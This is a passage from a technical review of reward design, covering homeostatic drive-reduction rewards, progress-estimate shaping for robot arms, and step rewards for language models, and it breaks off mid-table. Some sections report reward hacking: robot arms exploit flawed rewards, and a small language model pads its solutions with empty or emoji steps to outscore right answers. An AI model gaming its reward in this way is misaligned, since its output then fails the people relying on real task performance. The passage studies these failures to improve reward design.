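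This defence works only when the body eventually ends up better off. Keramati and Gutkin concede that parents may sacrifice their own stability for their offspring, and that the theory covers only rewards that depend on a regulated variable. They leave social rewards and novelty as open problems. Yoshida and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite a proposal by Juechems and Summerfield that people set financial goals which act as setpoints, and recordings suggesting that the brain regulates social contact in a similar way. Researchers can at least measure a neural signal for social contact, but they might have to infer a financial setpoint from what the person pursues, which would make the explanation circular again.

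The model's account of risk is also incomplete. For an animal 10 units short, losing 2 units brings a penalty of 44, while gaining 2 brings a reward of only 36. Yoshida and colleagues present this aversion to losses as a point of agreement with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's description of how people choose under risk. But the same drive also makes the animal avoid gambles over losses, because a certain loss of 2 units brings a penalty of 44, while an even chance of losing 4 or nothing brings an average penalty of 48. In prospect theory, people tend to do the opposite and gamble to avoid a sure loss. The 2014 paper acknowledges that explaining this asymmetry would take a more general drive function.

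The drive is also symmetric around the setpoint, which doesn't suit some variables. A person whose temperature is 45 °C, 8 degrees above normal, is beyond recovery, but the drive is the same at 29 °C, which people often survive with treatment. The formula also has no weights, so the relative urgency of a degree of fever and a gram of glucose depends on the units the modeller chooses.

Keramati and Gutkin suggested that a setpoint which shifts with experience might explain obesity and drug addiction. Yoshida and colleagues report that a later version of the model with such a setpoint reproduces escalating cocaine use and relapses that depend on the dose. Letting the setpoint move makes the theory looser, since it is then compatible with more kinds of behaviour.

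### Bodies that change while the animal does nothing

In the basic equations, only outcomes change the body. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021), Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues object that an agent built this way could reach its setpoint once and never act again. The criticism is fair for the equations but not for all the simulations, because the risk experiment included energy expenditure. Laurencon and colleagues also point out that γ discounts each action equally, whether it takes a second or an hour.

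Their version runs in continuous time. The body drifts by itself, and the reward at each moment is the rate at which the drive is falling. A satisfied agent that does nothing therefore starts to receive a negative reward as soon as its reserves run down. If V is the discounted reward from now on and J is the discounted drive from now on, then

V = D + ln(γ) · J.

The logarithm of γ is negative, so maximising V again means minimising J. For example, if a body stays 10 units from its setpoint forever, its drive equals that distance, and γ is 0.99 per unit of time, then J is about 995. Multiplying J by ln(0.99) gives −10, which cancels the leading term of 10. V is therefore zero, as it should be when the drive never changes.

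Laurencon and colleagues trained their agents on the drive itself instead of this reward, because a common method for learning action values becomes unreliable when time steps are very short. The agents estimated J directly and chose actions that would lower it. The equivalence result justifies this switch.

The simulated agent had to find hidden resources, and it grew tired and needed sleep. After training, its estimates of J were lowest near whichever resource it lacked. A later simulation in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) used two resources with setpoints of 1 and 2. After 6,000 iterations the agent was only just reaching the first setpoint. By 8,000 it was approaching the second, and by 14,000 its behaviour had levelled off with both resources close to their setpoints.

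Early in training, both resource levels fell below zero and the agent carried on, whereas an animal would have died. Neither simulation included chance events or other animals, and both papers warn that learning becomes difficult when there are many internal variables. Yoshida and colleagues cite a possible remedy from Dulberg and colleagues, who gave each need its own learner and had the learners compete to choose the next action. The continuous-time simulations also had no comparison group trained with a different reward, so they can't show whether the agents learned anything from the drive-based reward that they wouldn't have learned from a simple reward for eating.

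## Simulated bodies that must keep themselves fed: a comparison of reward designs

Testing whether drive reduction is a good reward requires training the same simulated body on other rewards too. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) does this with deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks choose the actions and estimate their value. The agents controlled the body's movements directly, so they had to learn to move as well as to eat. Among the homeostatic rewards proposed in earlier studies, those based on the difference in drive performed best.

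*Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2024) reports the same result. In both of the benchmark environments built for the study, the trained agents changed their behaviour according to the state of their bodies. The two papers share their authors and their approach, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to two. In a smaller simulation, Cos, Canamero and colleagues (2013) also found that how an agent's internal state modifies its reward strongly affects how stable the agent keeps its body.

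Keramati and Gutkin proved that when the discount factor γ is below 1, maximising drive reduction also minimises drive over time. So if an agent does better when rewarded for reducing its drive D than when given a reward of −D at every step, the cause must be the training, the way episodes end, or some other term in the reward.

### A body with two kinds of food

*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) describes one such body and its reward in full. The body has four legs and eight motorised joints, and lives in a walled arena with ten red and ten blue food balls. Every twentieth of a second, a network sets the torque of each joint. Its inputs are the body's posture and joint angles, the distance to the nearest ball of each colour in every direction, and the body's levels of a red and a blue nutrient.

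Each nutrient has a setpoint of 0 and falls by 0.00015 per step. Eating a ball raises the nutrient of that colour by 0.1, which offsets 667 steps of decline, or about 33 seconds. If either level leaves the range from −1 to 1, the body dies and the episode ends. A body that starts at its setpoints and never eats lasts about five and a half minutes. Episodes last at most 50 minutes, and a body needs about 90 balls of each colour to stay near its setpoints for that long.

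The drive is the sum of the squared gaps, D = s_red² + s_blue², and the reward for each step is

R = 100 × (D before − D after) − 0.005 × (posture error)² − 0.0005 × (torque)².

The last two terms penalise tilting and effort, with weights taken from the 2021 study. No term rewards walking itself, so the agent learns to walk only because it needs to reach food.

When the body is 0.5 short of red and has enough blue, eating a red ball gives a reward of 9. The reward falls to 1 when the body is 0.1 short, 0 when it is 0.05 short, and −1 at the setpoint. While the body is 0.5 short and not eating, it receives only about −0.015 per step as its hunger grows. With a reward of −100D, it would receive −25 per step instead.

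The reward also penalises posture and effort, so a fair comparison of the two designs has to rescale one of them. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 times the drive difference corresponds to −D per step. Using −100D instead, with the other terms unchanged, would make effort count for a hundredth as much relative to food.

### Why one reward can be easier to learn from

Write D for the drive before a step and D' for the drive after it. The drive difference splits into two parts:

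D − D' = −(1 − γ)D' + (D − γD').

The term −(1 − γ)D' is the state reward on a smaller scale. The rest, D − γD', is the discounted difference reward with Φ = −D. So the drive-reduction reward is a state reward with potential-based shaping already added. (Yoshida and colleagues mention in their 2025 perspective that the 2024 comparison related the homeostatic reward to shaping.)

By Wiewiora's equivalence, a learner that keeps its values in a table would learn the same way from the scaled state reward alone if its initial estimate for every action were −D. On that scale, −D is the return from staying at drive D forever. The shaping therefore starts the learner with the guess that its drive won't change, which is a good guess for a body that takes minutes to starve. The equivalence isn't exact for neural networks, but choosing initial estimates is a problem for them too.

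Suppose an agent is stuck at a drive D of 5 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The value of its state is −500 if the reward is −D, but 0 if the reward is the drive difference. A new network already predicts roughly 0.

The group's later studies use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate values. PPO makes an action more likely if the outcome was better than the value network predicted, so a wrong prediction affects what the agent learns. With the settings in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, a prediction error n steps after the action is weighted by about 0.94ⁿ. The table shows the credit for three actions when the value network still predicts 0 everywhere and the drive stays constant afterwards.

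| Action | Credit under −D | Credit under drive difference |
|---|---|---|
| Wait at a drive of 1 | −17 | 0 |
| Wait at a drive of 5 | −84 | 0 |
| Drink, lowering the drive from 5 to 4 | −67 | 1 |

Under −D, the useful drink gets far less credit than doing nothing at a drive of 1, because the reward mostly reflects how thirsty the agent already was. Once the value network has learned that a drive of 5 is worth −500 and a drive of 4 is worth −400, the drink gets a credit of 100 and waiting gets 0, which is the right ranking. Until then, differences between states add a lot of noise to the comparison between actions. Rewarding the drive difference ranks the actions correctly from the first step.

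PPO programs often limit the harm that the larger numbers do to the choice of actions by rescaling each batch of credits to a standard size, as the program in the coupling study does. A credit of 100 then need not produce a bigger change than a credit of 1. The value network's outputs still have to move further to reach the larger numbers, though.

An agent whose training doesn't depend on value estimates should have less trouble with a state reward. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) describes agents that minimise the sum of their homeostatic errors and the cost of moving. The researchers computed the best policies directly in simple one-dimensional environments and used evolutionary algorithms in two-dimensional ones. When resources were sparse, the agents planned ahead. The researchers didn't compare this reward with another, so the work shows only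 that a state penalty can produce sensible foraging.

### Death as an escape from negative reward

Suppose the agent still has a drive of 5, with γ = 0.99, and dies when its drive reaches 10. To keep the arithmetic short, assume it can die in one step, perhaps by eating something harmful. It can also stay at 5, or walk 20 steps to food that permanently lowers its drive to 0.

| Choice | Return under −D | Return under drive difference |
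|---|---|---|
| Stay at a drive of 5 forever | −500 | 0 |
| Walk 20 steps, eat and stay at 0 | −91 | 4.1 |
| Die on the next step | −10 | −5 |

Under −D, the agent gets the most reward by dying, even when food is within sight. It receives −5 at every step it stays alive, while death gives −10 once and ends all penalties. Under the drive difference, the agent receives 0 for staying alive at a constant drive and −5 for the rise in drive that kills it.

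Without the end term, the drive difference would have the same flaw, because it is only a scaled state reward plus shaping. The difference in outcome comes from counting the real drive at the moment of death. That has the same effect on the return as leaving the dead agent at a drive of 10 forever. To get the same protection from −D, a designer would have to add a penalty of 990 for dying. (Grześ's rule of counting the final potential as zero would remove the protection here.)

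Another common fix is to add a constant reward for each step the agent survives. With a reward of 10 − D, living is never worse than being dead, but the value of a satisfied state becomes 1,000, so the network still has to learn large numbers.

The drive difference also does not protect against every kind of death, because it penalises dying only through the rise in drive that comes before it. Suppose the agent's drive will climb steadily from 5 to 9 over 20 steps and stay there, whatever the agent does. Living on then returns about −3.6, while a fatal fall at a drive of 5 returns 0. If accidents can kill a body that is still fairly well fed, the designer needs a separate penalty for them.

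The escape matters more when an agent can reach it quickly. The four-legged body takes thousands of steps to starve from its setpoint, and at γ = 0.99 an end that far off is discounted to almost nothing. Overeating is quicker, since ten balls of one colour take a body from the setpoint to its upper limit. A trained agent that can keep its drive near zero has little to escape from. The risk is greatest early in training, when an agent hasn't yet learned to lower its drive and a short life already looks better than a long one.

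Either the noisy credit or the early deaths could explain why the drive difference ranked higher, and the ranking alone doesn't show which. An experimenter could test this by adding the 990-point penalty to −D. If that closed the gap, the early deaths were the cause. Otherwise, the next thing to try would be starting the value network near −D/(1 − γ).

### Resting, exploring and overshooting

In the nutrition study, the reward always had the same form, so its findings about behaviour near the setpoint come from a single design. The researchers varied the metabolism and, in a later experiment, the weight of each nutrient.

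Because food comes in lumps of 0.1, a body can't stay exactly at its setpoint. If it waits until it is 0.1 short and eats back to the setpoint, its squared gap averages about 0.0033. If it eats at 0.05 short and overshoots to 0.05 over, the average is about 0.0008, so it does better to overshoot slightly and let metabolism correct the surplus. The meal itself earns no reward. The body then gains 0.25 as it burns the surplus and loses 0.25 as it becomes hungry again, and discounting makes the earlier gain count for slightly more.

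With separate nutrients, the trained agents chose food of the colour that supplied the nutrient they were short of. In another version, a surplus of one nutrient made up for a shortage of the other, so a body seldom had too little of one and too much of the other. These agents ate only when they were short of both. They approached food at almost regular intervals and then stopped. The effort penalty also gave them a reason to rest between meals, so the stopping can't be attributed to the drive difference alone.

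Yoshida and colleagues then stopped the trained agents' learning and gave them food with a fixed mixture of nutrients, as biologists do with real animals. Suppose each ball contains 0.02 of red and 0.08 of blue. Over the 8,000 steps of a test, a body uses 1.2 of each, so no number of balls can match both needs exactly. The table shows the ideal compromise under each metabolism.

| Metabolism | Balls eaten | Red intake against need | Blue intake against need |
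|---|---|---|---|
| Separate nutrients | about 18 | −0.85 | +0.21 |
| Surplus replaces shortage | 24 | −0.72 | +0.72 |
| Red doesn't matter | 15 | −0.90 | 0 |

Biologists have observed all three patterns in locusts, and the simulated bodies broadly reproduced them. The same reward can therefore lead an agent to eat 15 balls or 24, depending on what counts as a shortage in its body. The one clear departure from the ideal was that agents with separate nutrients ate too much when the food was mostly red. They had learned in training that blue balls cure a shortage of blue, and by then the reward could no longer change what they did, so they kept collecting blue balls even though these now contained mostly red.

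The averages include only agents that survived the full 8,000 steps. They exclude any agent that overate until it died, so the compromises probably look somewhat better than they were.

The weighting experiment shows that an agent's drive may not match what it needs to survive, because a designer who gives a need a low weight also lowers the penalty for dying of it. The researchers trained agents that put up to 16 times as much weight on blue as on red, and the gap between red and its setpoint grew as red's weight shrank. At 16 to 1, an agent that slides from the setpoint to death for lack of red loses about 12 points of reward, compared with 100 at equal weights, though the fatal limit is the same. On some test foods, fewer than half of the 20 agents survived, and the researchers left those results out.

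A suitable reward is not enough to make an agent explore. Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, gave an agent one energy level with the usual limits of −1 and 1. At each step the agent could rest or look for food in one of three places. Its energy fell by 0.05 per step and rose by 0.12 when it ate. The right place supplied food 90% of the time, and the food moved about once every hundred steps.

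Guessing at random brings in 0.036 per step on average, so the agent starves. Always choosing the right place brings in 0.108, more than twice what it needs, so an agent that knows where the food is can rest about half the time. Looking only one step ahead, it should try for food when its energy is below −0.01 and rest when it is above. (Yoshida also added a small penalty for every action except resting, to make the behaviour easier to see.)

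Agents that had a memory and could observe their energy, last action and last reward soon survived for the full 2,000 steps. Agents that observed their energy and last action but not the reward learned less efficiently, though they still outlived agents that observed only their energy. In an example run, an agent that observed its energy and last action changed its choices when the food moved and kept its energy under control. An agent that observed energy alone survived only when the food happened to stay in one place. Every agent had the drive-difference reward, so these differences reflect what an agent must observe in order to explore. An agent that doesn't know its last action can't tell which choice made its energy rise or fall.

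### When a partner's death ends the episode

The study of coupled agents also uses the drive difference throughout, and varies how much one agent knows and cares about another. In its simplest game, two agents each have either high or low energy. Only one, the feeder, has access to food, and at each step it can eat or pass food to its partner. An agent with high energy drops to low energy with probability 0.1 per step unless it receives food. The episode ends once either agent has been low for ten steps in a row.

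A feeder whose drive depended only on its own energy hardly ever passed food, even when it could see that its partner was low on energy. When the researchers added half of the partner's drive to the feeder's own, the feeder learned to keep both alive. They conclude that self-regulating agents will help each other only if their drives are coupled in this way.

That conclusion depends partly on the reward. The drive is about 0.05 at high energy and 3.0 at low energy. A feeder that always eats stays at high energy and gets a reward of 0 per step, so it loses no future reward when its partner's death ends the episode. If it passes food once, it has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy and losing 2.94 in reward, but it can recover almost all of that by eating on the next step. The expected loss from passing is only about 0.003, but the feeder gains nothing to offset it.

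Under −D, the feeder would have a small incentive to let its partner die, because the death would end the episode and even high energy gives a reward of −0.05 per step. If the feeder instead received 1 for each step that the episode continued, an endless future would be worth 100, and a purely selfish feeder would have a strong incentive to pass food. The researchers didn't try this, so their result is about selfish agents with nothing to lose when the episode ends. Such a reward would arguably be a cheat, since a neighbour's death doesn't normally end an animal's own life.

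In a larger version, the feeder had to carry food along a row of five positions, and it inferred its partner's energy from an outward expression. Over 20 runs, feeders that observed the expression but weren't coupled to the partner kept the pair alive for 356 ± 29 steps. An unfed partner that started at its setpoint would last 333 steps, so these feeders barely helped. Coupled feeders that had learned to read the expression but didn't use it to choose actions lasted 2,147 ± 558 steps, and those that also used the inferred energy to choose actions lasted 2,812 ± 368.

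Coupled feeders that couldn't observe their partner's energy when choosing an action fed the partner at many different energy levels, and the partner's drive varied widely. The drive in this version is the squared gap, so overfeeding lowers the feeder's reward just as underfeeding does. But this penalty can't teach a feeder to stop at the right moment if it can't observe the partner's energy.

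## Robot arms trained on estimates of task progress

The drive in a simulated body is a number that the designer can calculate exactly at every step. A designer who wants a robot arm to fold a towel has only pictures from a few cameras. Rewarding the arm only for finishing teaches it little, because an untrained arm hardly ever folds a towel by accident. Another option is to reward the smaller actions that make up the task.

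That option can fail much as the bicycle's reward did. In *Good Robot!*, Hundt, Killeen and colleagues (2019) gave a simulated arm a reward of 1 for each successful grasp or placement while it learned to arrange four blocks in a stack or a row. In one case the arm kept picking up the same block and putting it down in the same spot. It completed none of its trials, although 99% of its grasps succeeded. Taking a block off a stack earned the same reward as picking up a new one.

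Hundt and colleagues then withheld the reward for any action that reduced the height of the stack or the length of the row, and reset the scene whenever this happened. The share of completed trials rose from 13% at best to about 94%. (The new reward and the resets came together, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.)

A program can easily measure the height of a stack. Progress is harder to measure in tasks involving towels, zips and electrical circuits, so researchers have started to train models that estimate it from images.

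### How a model learns to estimate progress

Tan and colleagues built Robo-Dopamine around a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Their training data included about 3,400 hours of video of real robots, simulated robots and people doing more than 350 everyday tasks. In each successful recording, annotators marked where one subtask ended and the next began. A program then picked the same number of frames from each subtask and gave them evenly spaced progress values, from 0 at the start of the task to 1 at the end. In a task with four subtasks, each subtask therefore counts as a quarter of the progress, however long it took.

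The model takes a description of the task, one image each of its start and goal, and two sets of camera images, from before and after a stretch of movement. It outputs a percentage from −100 to +100. A gain is measured as a share of the progress that remained, and a loss as a share of the progress already made. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 covers half of the remaining 0.4, so the correct output is +50%. Going back from 0.8 to 0.6 loses a quarter of the progress made, so the correct output is −25%. A running estimate of progress built from these percentages can never go below 0 or above 1. To make examples of lost progress, Tan and colleagues swap the order of two frames from a recording.

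Errors in a running estimate can build up, so the program averages three estimates. The first adds the latest change to the previous estimate, the second compares the current images with the start, and the third compares them with the goal. Before training an arm on a new task, Tan and colleagues adjust the model with a single human demonstration.

The average serves as the potential, Φ. At each step the arm receives

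reward = c + γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where c is a completion reward of 1 if the estimate has reached 0.95, and 0 otherwise. Using the estimate to detect completion lets a real arm train without a person watching all the time.

### Results in simulation and on real arms

Tan and colleagues compared this reward with a reward for completion alone. They measured learning speed by the number of episodes an arm took to reach 80% of its final success rate.

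| | Completion reward alone | With progress estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 10 simulated tasks | 79.9% | 81.0% |
| Episodes to 80% of final success | 560 | 395 |
| Success on 8 real tasks | 68.0% | 95.2% |
| Episodes to 80% of final success | 183 | 150 |

The simulated arms performed about equally well in the end, but those trained with progress estimates learned in 29% fewer episodes. This fits the policy-invariance theorem, under which shaping can change how fast an agent learns but not which policy is best.

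On the real arms, final success differed by 27 percentage points. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't apply to an arm that stops training early. Training on a real robot is slow (150 episodes took about an hour), and the arms with only a completion reward might have caught up later. The episode counts also understate the gap, because the 183 episodes brought an arm to about 54% success, while the 150 brought it to about 76%.

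### Why an arm might stall just before the finish

Tan and colleagues also trained arms on three of the real tasks without the discounted difference form, apparently using the plain difference instead. Success fell from 85.0% to 41.3%. They report that the arms learned to reach "good-enough" states and then stagnated, which they take as confirmation that the plain difference rewards an agent for stagnating.

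As the linger-or-finish example showed, the plain difference favours a finish that is certain to succeed, but it can deter an arm from trying a risky one. The last step of a real task is often the hardest, and even a completion reward may not get the arm to attempt it. Suppose the arm has brought a task to Φ = 0.9. An attempt to finish succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise drops the progress to 0 permanently, perhaps because the part falls off the table.

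If the reward is the plain difference in estimated progress, plus 1 for completion, a successful attempt earns 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 and a failed one earns −0.9. With a 0.3 chance of success, an attempt earns 0.3 × 1.1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = −0.30 on average, so the arm does better to stay put and earn 0.

Under the discounted difference, with the potential set to zero when the episode ends, success earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and failure again earns −0.9, so the attempt is now worth −0.60. Staying put brings a small penalty at every step, and these penalties add up to −0.90 over an endless wait. The arm therefore tries, because the attempt is worth more than waiting.

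| Reward | Attempt to finish | Stay at 0.9 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion reward alone | 0.30 | 0 | Attempt |
| Completion reward and discounted difference | −0.60 | −0.90 | Attempt |
| Completion reward and plain difference | −0.30 | 0 | Stay |
| Plain difference alone | −0.60 | 0 | Stay |

The discounted difference lowers the value of both choices by 0.9, so the gap between them stays at 0.30. The plain difference penalizes the arm for progress it loses in a failed attempt. Under the plain difference, the arm should attempt the finish only if its chance of success is above 45% with the completion reward, or above 90% without it.

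The arm stalls because it would lose reward by failing. Waiting earns it nothing, contrary to Tan and colleagues' explanation.

As before, the threshold is lower if the arm can recover. If the arm can return from 0 to 0.9 in 50 steps and retry without limit, the threshold falls from 45% to about 24% at γ = 0.98, the value used on the real arms. An arm with a 30% chance of success should then keep trying. An arm that misses a socket by a millimetre can usually try again immediately. A failure that ends the episode affects the return in the same way as a permanent one.

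So it matters a good deal whether the arms in the comparison still had a completion reward, but Tan and colleagues don't specify this in the paper or its appendix. If they removed the completion reward along with the discounted form, the arms had lost most of their incentive to finish, and the fall to 41.3% is weaker evidence about the difference between the two forms. They also don't specify which potential they counted at the end of an episode, but in this example that wouldn't change the arm's choice. With γ = 0.99, counting the real potential of 1 at the goal raises the value of the attempt from −0.60 to about −0.30, which is still better than −0.90.

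Another possible explanation is that the discounted difference gives an arm that hasn't yet discovered the completion reward an immediate reason to try something else, which the plain difference doesn't. At γ = 0.98, an arm that waits at a progress estimate of 0.9 loses 0.018 per step under the discounted difference and nothing under the plain difference.

If three of the eight tasks averaged 85.0%, the other five would have to average 101% to bring the overall figure to 95.2%. The arms in this comparison must therefore have been trained or tested under different conditions from those in the main results. This means the 41.3% is comparable only with the 85.0%.

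An experimenter could test the risk explanation by keeping the completion reward in both versions and starting the arms at Φ = 0.9 on tasks with different chances of success. If failure is permanent, arms trained on the plain difference should stall when the chance of success is below about 45% and continue when it is higher. Stalling on tasks that are nearly certain to succeed would suggest a problem in learning.

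A designer can also avoid step-by-step rewards. In *SRPO*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the arm one reward per attempt. A successful attempt earns 1, and a failed attempt earns a score between 0 and 1 based on how closely its recording resembles those of successful attempts. They chose this because overly detailed hand-written rewards can lead an arm to settle on an inferior solution.

Partial credit for a whole attempt can still discourage risk. If success scored 1, waiting near the finish 0.9 and a botched attempt 0.2, an agent with a 30% chance of success would average 0.44 by trying. That is less than half what it would get by waiting. This effect evidently did little harm in Fei and colleagues' simulated tasks, where the success rate rose from 48.9% to 99.2%.

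### What an arm can gain from a wrong estimate

So far the potential has measured progress accurately, but a learned estimate makes mistakes. Suppose a half-inserted plug looks almost fully inserted from one angle. When the arm turns the plug to that angle, the estimate jumps from 0.5 to 0.9.

Under the plain difference, the arm gains 0.4 and keeps it by holding the pose. Under the discounted difference with γ = 0.98, the arm gains 0.382 on the first step and loses 0.41 on the next if it turns the plug back. The discounted total is then −0.0198, the same as for holding still at 0.5 for two steps. If the arm holds the pose instead, the small penalties for waiting at 0.9 eventually cancel the gain.

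Robo-Dopamine's estimate depends partly on earlier events in the episode, but the rewards still cancel because the program subtracts the same score it added, as in Devlin and Kudenko's rule.

The completion reward has no such protection, because it comes from the same estimate. If the arm can always reach a pose that the model scores at 0.96, it can earn 1 every time without completing the task, while actually trying to complete it with a 30% chance of success earns 0.3 on average. Shaping doesn't correct this or any other mistake in the task's own reward, so Tan and colleagues' guarantee applies only to the task as the model scores it.

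They tested how well the model recognises a finished task on 180 recordings of real arms, split equally between successes, partial successes and failures. It classified 92.8% correctly, against 83.9% for GPT-5, a general-purpose model. The test counted a task as finished if the final estimate was above 0.8 and the average over the last third of the recording was above 0.6, which is a looser rule than the reward uses. An arm in training may run into mistakes much more often than the 13 in 180 found here, because training pushes it towards any state that the model overrates.

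The running part of the estimate could create a loop like the bicycle's. For example, the model might add 10% of the remaining progress each time the arm grasps a cup but not subtract anything when the arm drops it. If the program only added up these changes, the estimate would pass 0.95 after 29 rounds of grasping and dropping and trigger the completion reward. Averaging in the comparisons with the start and the goal prevents this. If both comparisons put a held cup at 0.1, the average stays below 0.15 however often the arm repeats the loop.

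In the three-task comparison, success fell from 85.0% to 70.0% when Tan and colleagues used only the running estimate, to 65.7% with only the comparison to the start, and to 62.5% with only the comparison to the goal. Success fell to 63.2% when they skipped the demonstration for the new task, and they report that the model then sometimes gave positive rewards for poor actions.

They also propose an optional check for unfamiliar situations, where the comparisons with the start and the goal tend to disagree. The program gives each new estimate a weight that shrinks as the disagreement grows. With the setting from their simulations, estimates of 0.50 and 0.55 get a weight of about 0.83. Estimates of 0.3 and 0.7 get a weight of about 0.000003, so the program in effect keeps its previous estimate. This blocks false gains but also real losses. If the arm knocks a cup into a position that the model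 has never seen, the estimate may stay where it was before the accident.

The estimate does fall after some real setbacks. In one demonstration, a person moved the target board while a trained arm was about to insert a block. The arm missed, the estimate dropped sharply, and the arm then realigned the block and inserted it. Tan and colleagues say the drop guided the recovery. However, the reward affects a policy only through training, and the trained arm was choosing its movements from camera images. The demonstration is good evidence that the estimate can fall when it should and that the policy can recover, but not that the drop guided the recovery.

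### Training an estimate to fall when progress is lost

Swapping two frames of a successful recording gives a model examples of lost progress, but only in situations that occur during success. The training data may never include a cup lying on its side behind the stove, for example. Many other progress models are trained with the time elapsed in a successful recording as the label, so they learn that later frames always show more progress.

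*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds recordings of real failures. Nobody can say exactly how much progress remains after an arm drops a cup, but it is clearly less than just before the drop, so the training uses only this comparison.

Human annotators and a language model marked where the arm stopped making progress, lost progress and recovered. The final collection contains 72,592 recordings, about two-thirds of them failures. If the arm drops something and never recovers it, the training penalises any later estimate unless it is at least 0.1 lower than the estimate before the drop. If the estimate was 0.6 before the drop, a later estimate of 0.65 gives a penalty of (0.65 − 0.6 + 0.1)² = 0.0225, and one of 0.5 or lower gives none. Successful recordings still use elapsed time as the label, which fixes the scale from 0 to 1.

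In a controlled comparison on four simulated tasks, Nie and colleagues varied what the model learned from and used each version to train arms. They also measured how often the model's estimate was lower after a loss of progress, using recordings it had not seen. Success is averaged over an arm's whole training, so it reflects how quickly the arm learned as well as its final result.

| What the model learned from | Estimate lower after a loss | Average success of the arms |
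|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 41.6% | 19.6% |
| Comparisons | 58.9% | 8.3% |
| Both | 54.5% | 36.7% |
| No model, completion reward alone | – | 14.9% |

The model trained only on comparisons put losses in the right order most often, but all its estimates lay between about 0.001 and 0.005, so the rewards were too small for the arm to learn much. Training the model both ways produced the best arms by a wide margin. Even so, the estimate failed to fall in nearly half of the comparisons where it should have, so the model had only partly learned to recognise a loss.

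Nie and colleagues also tried teaching the model to pick the successful attempt out of a pair. It chose correctly about 95% of the time on unseen recordings, but the arms averaged only 19.4%, no better than with elapsed time. Comparing whole attempts doesn't show which step went wrong.

The full Event2Reward system, which uses a newer model and far more training data, adds the discounted difference in potential to the task's own reward and sets the potential to zero when an episode ends. In simulation, this includes episodes that run out of time, so an arm gains nothing by holding a nearly finished state until the time limit.

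Nie and colleagues compared it with Robo-Dopamine on 40 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. They used the same discounted form for both, so differences in success come from the estimates.

| Group of ten tasks | Completion reward alone | Robo-Dopamine | Event2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 36.8% | 36.7% | 46.9% |
| Object | 47.4% | 57.6% | 72.2% |
| Goal | 66.4% | 64.0% | 76.3% |
| LIBERO-10 | 26.8% | 31.7% | 54.6% |

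On two of the four groups, arms trained with Robo-Dopamine's estimates did no better than arms trained with a completion reward alone, even though Robo-Dopamine's reward had the right form. The comparison somewhat favours Event2Reward, because Nie and colleagues adapted it with an average of 20 recordings per task, including failures, but gave Robo-Dopamine one successful demonstration per task, as its procedure prescribes.

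Nie and colleagues allowed 30 minutes of training on real arms. On three precise insertion tasks, average success was 60.0% with Event2Reward and 23.3% with a completion reward alone. On three tasks that involved stacking bowls, pressing buttons and putting vegetables on a plate, the averages were 90.0% and 66.7%. Each average comes from three training runs per task, with 20 test attempts per run.

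In these experiments a person decided whether each attempt had succeeded, so an arm could not earn the completion reward by reaching a pose that the model wrongly rated as finished. However, this requires someone to watch every attempt, which Tan and colleagues meant to avoid by using a threshold of 0.95.

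## Language models paid for each step of progress

A language model solves a mathematics problem by writing a series of steps that ends with an answer. The state is the problem plus everything written so far, and an action is the next step. A program can compare the final answer with the known one, so a completion reward is exact and easy to compute. But a model that almost never solves a hard problem learns almost nothing from this reward. When a long solution fails, the reward also doesn't show which step went wrong.

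Designers have three main options. They can reward only the final answer (an outcome reward). They can train a second model, called a process reward model, to score each step, and use its scores as rewards. Or they can reward each step by how much it changes the chance of success.

Training of this kind usually has no discounting (γ = 1). A solution can run to thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. With γ = 0.99 per token, a correct answer 1,000 tokens away would count for about 0.00004 of its full value. The model also decides when to stop. State reward and difference reward disagree most under these conditions, because without discounting the differences add up to just the last state's value minus the first's.

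Suppose a scorer gives a problem 0.3 before the model writes anything, and 0.8 after each step of a four-step solution. The four scores add up to 3.2. If the model then restates its result six times and each restatement also scores 0.8, the ten scores add up to 8.0. The changes in score add up to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 in both cases.

### Empty steps that earned more than a right answer

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) saw this happen in training and describe it in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. To label steps for their process reward model, they had a language model complete each partial solution eight times. If any completion reached the right answer, they labeled the latest step correct. An empty step added to a sound partial solution leaves the answer as easy to reach as before, so it also counts as correct.

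They then trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on the sum of the step scores plus a reward for the right answer. In their main experiments, a right answer added 5 and each step added up to 1, so six empty steps scored at 0.9 would outweigh a right answer. The trained model wrote long strings of very short steps. One solution, which scored about 146 in total, began with "Understand pattern" (0.98) and later included a step that was just an emoji (0.20).

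Two familiar remedies, a fixed penalty per step and averaging the step scores, don't reliably remove the gain from padding a solution. A penalty of 0.5 still leaves a gain of 0.3 for each added step scored at 0.8. Averaging removes the gain only when all the steps score the same. For example, a solution with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 averages 0.8, and adding six copies of a 0.9 step raises the average to 0.86. Gao and colleagues added repetition to correct solutions and found that the padded version could still score higher under either remedy.

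They proposed two others, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from every score and changes any positive result to zero, so good steps earn nothing and poor steps bring a penalty. Delta rewards each step except the last two with its own score minus the score of the *next* step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets only the reward for the answer.

Delta resembles the difference reward with its sign reversed. If the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, Delta gives −0.2, −0.2, 0.9 and 0, which add up to 0.5, the first step's score. The rewards from the second step onwards add up to 0.7, the second step's score. Training credits each step with the rewards from that point on, so each step gets credit only for its own quality.

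| Reward | Four steps scored 0.8 | Ten steps scored 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
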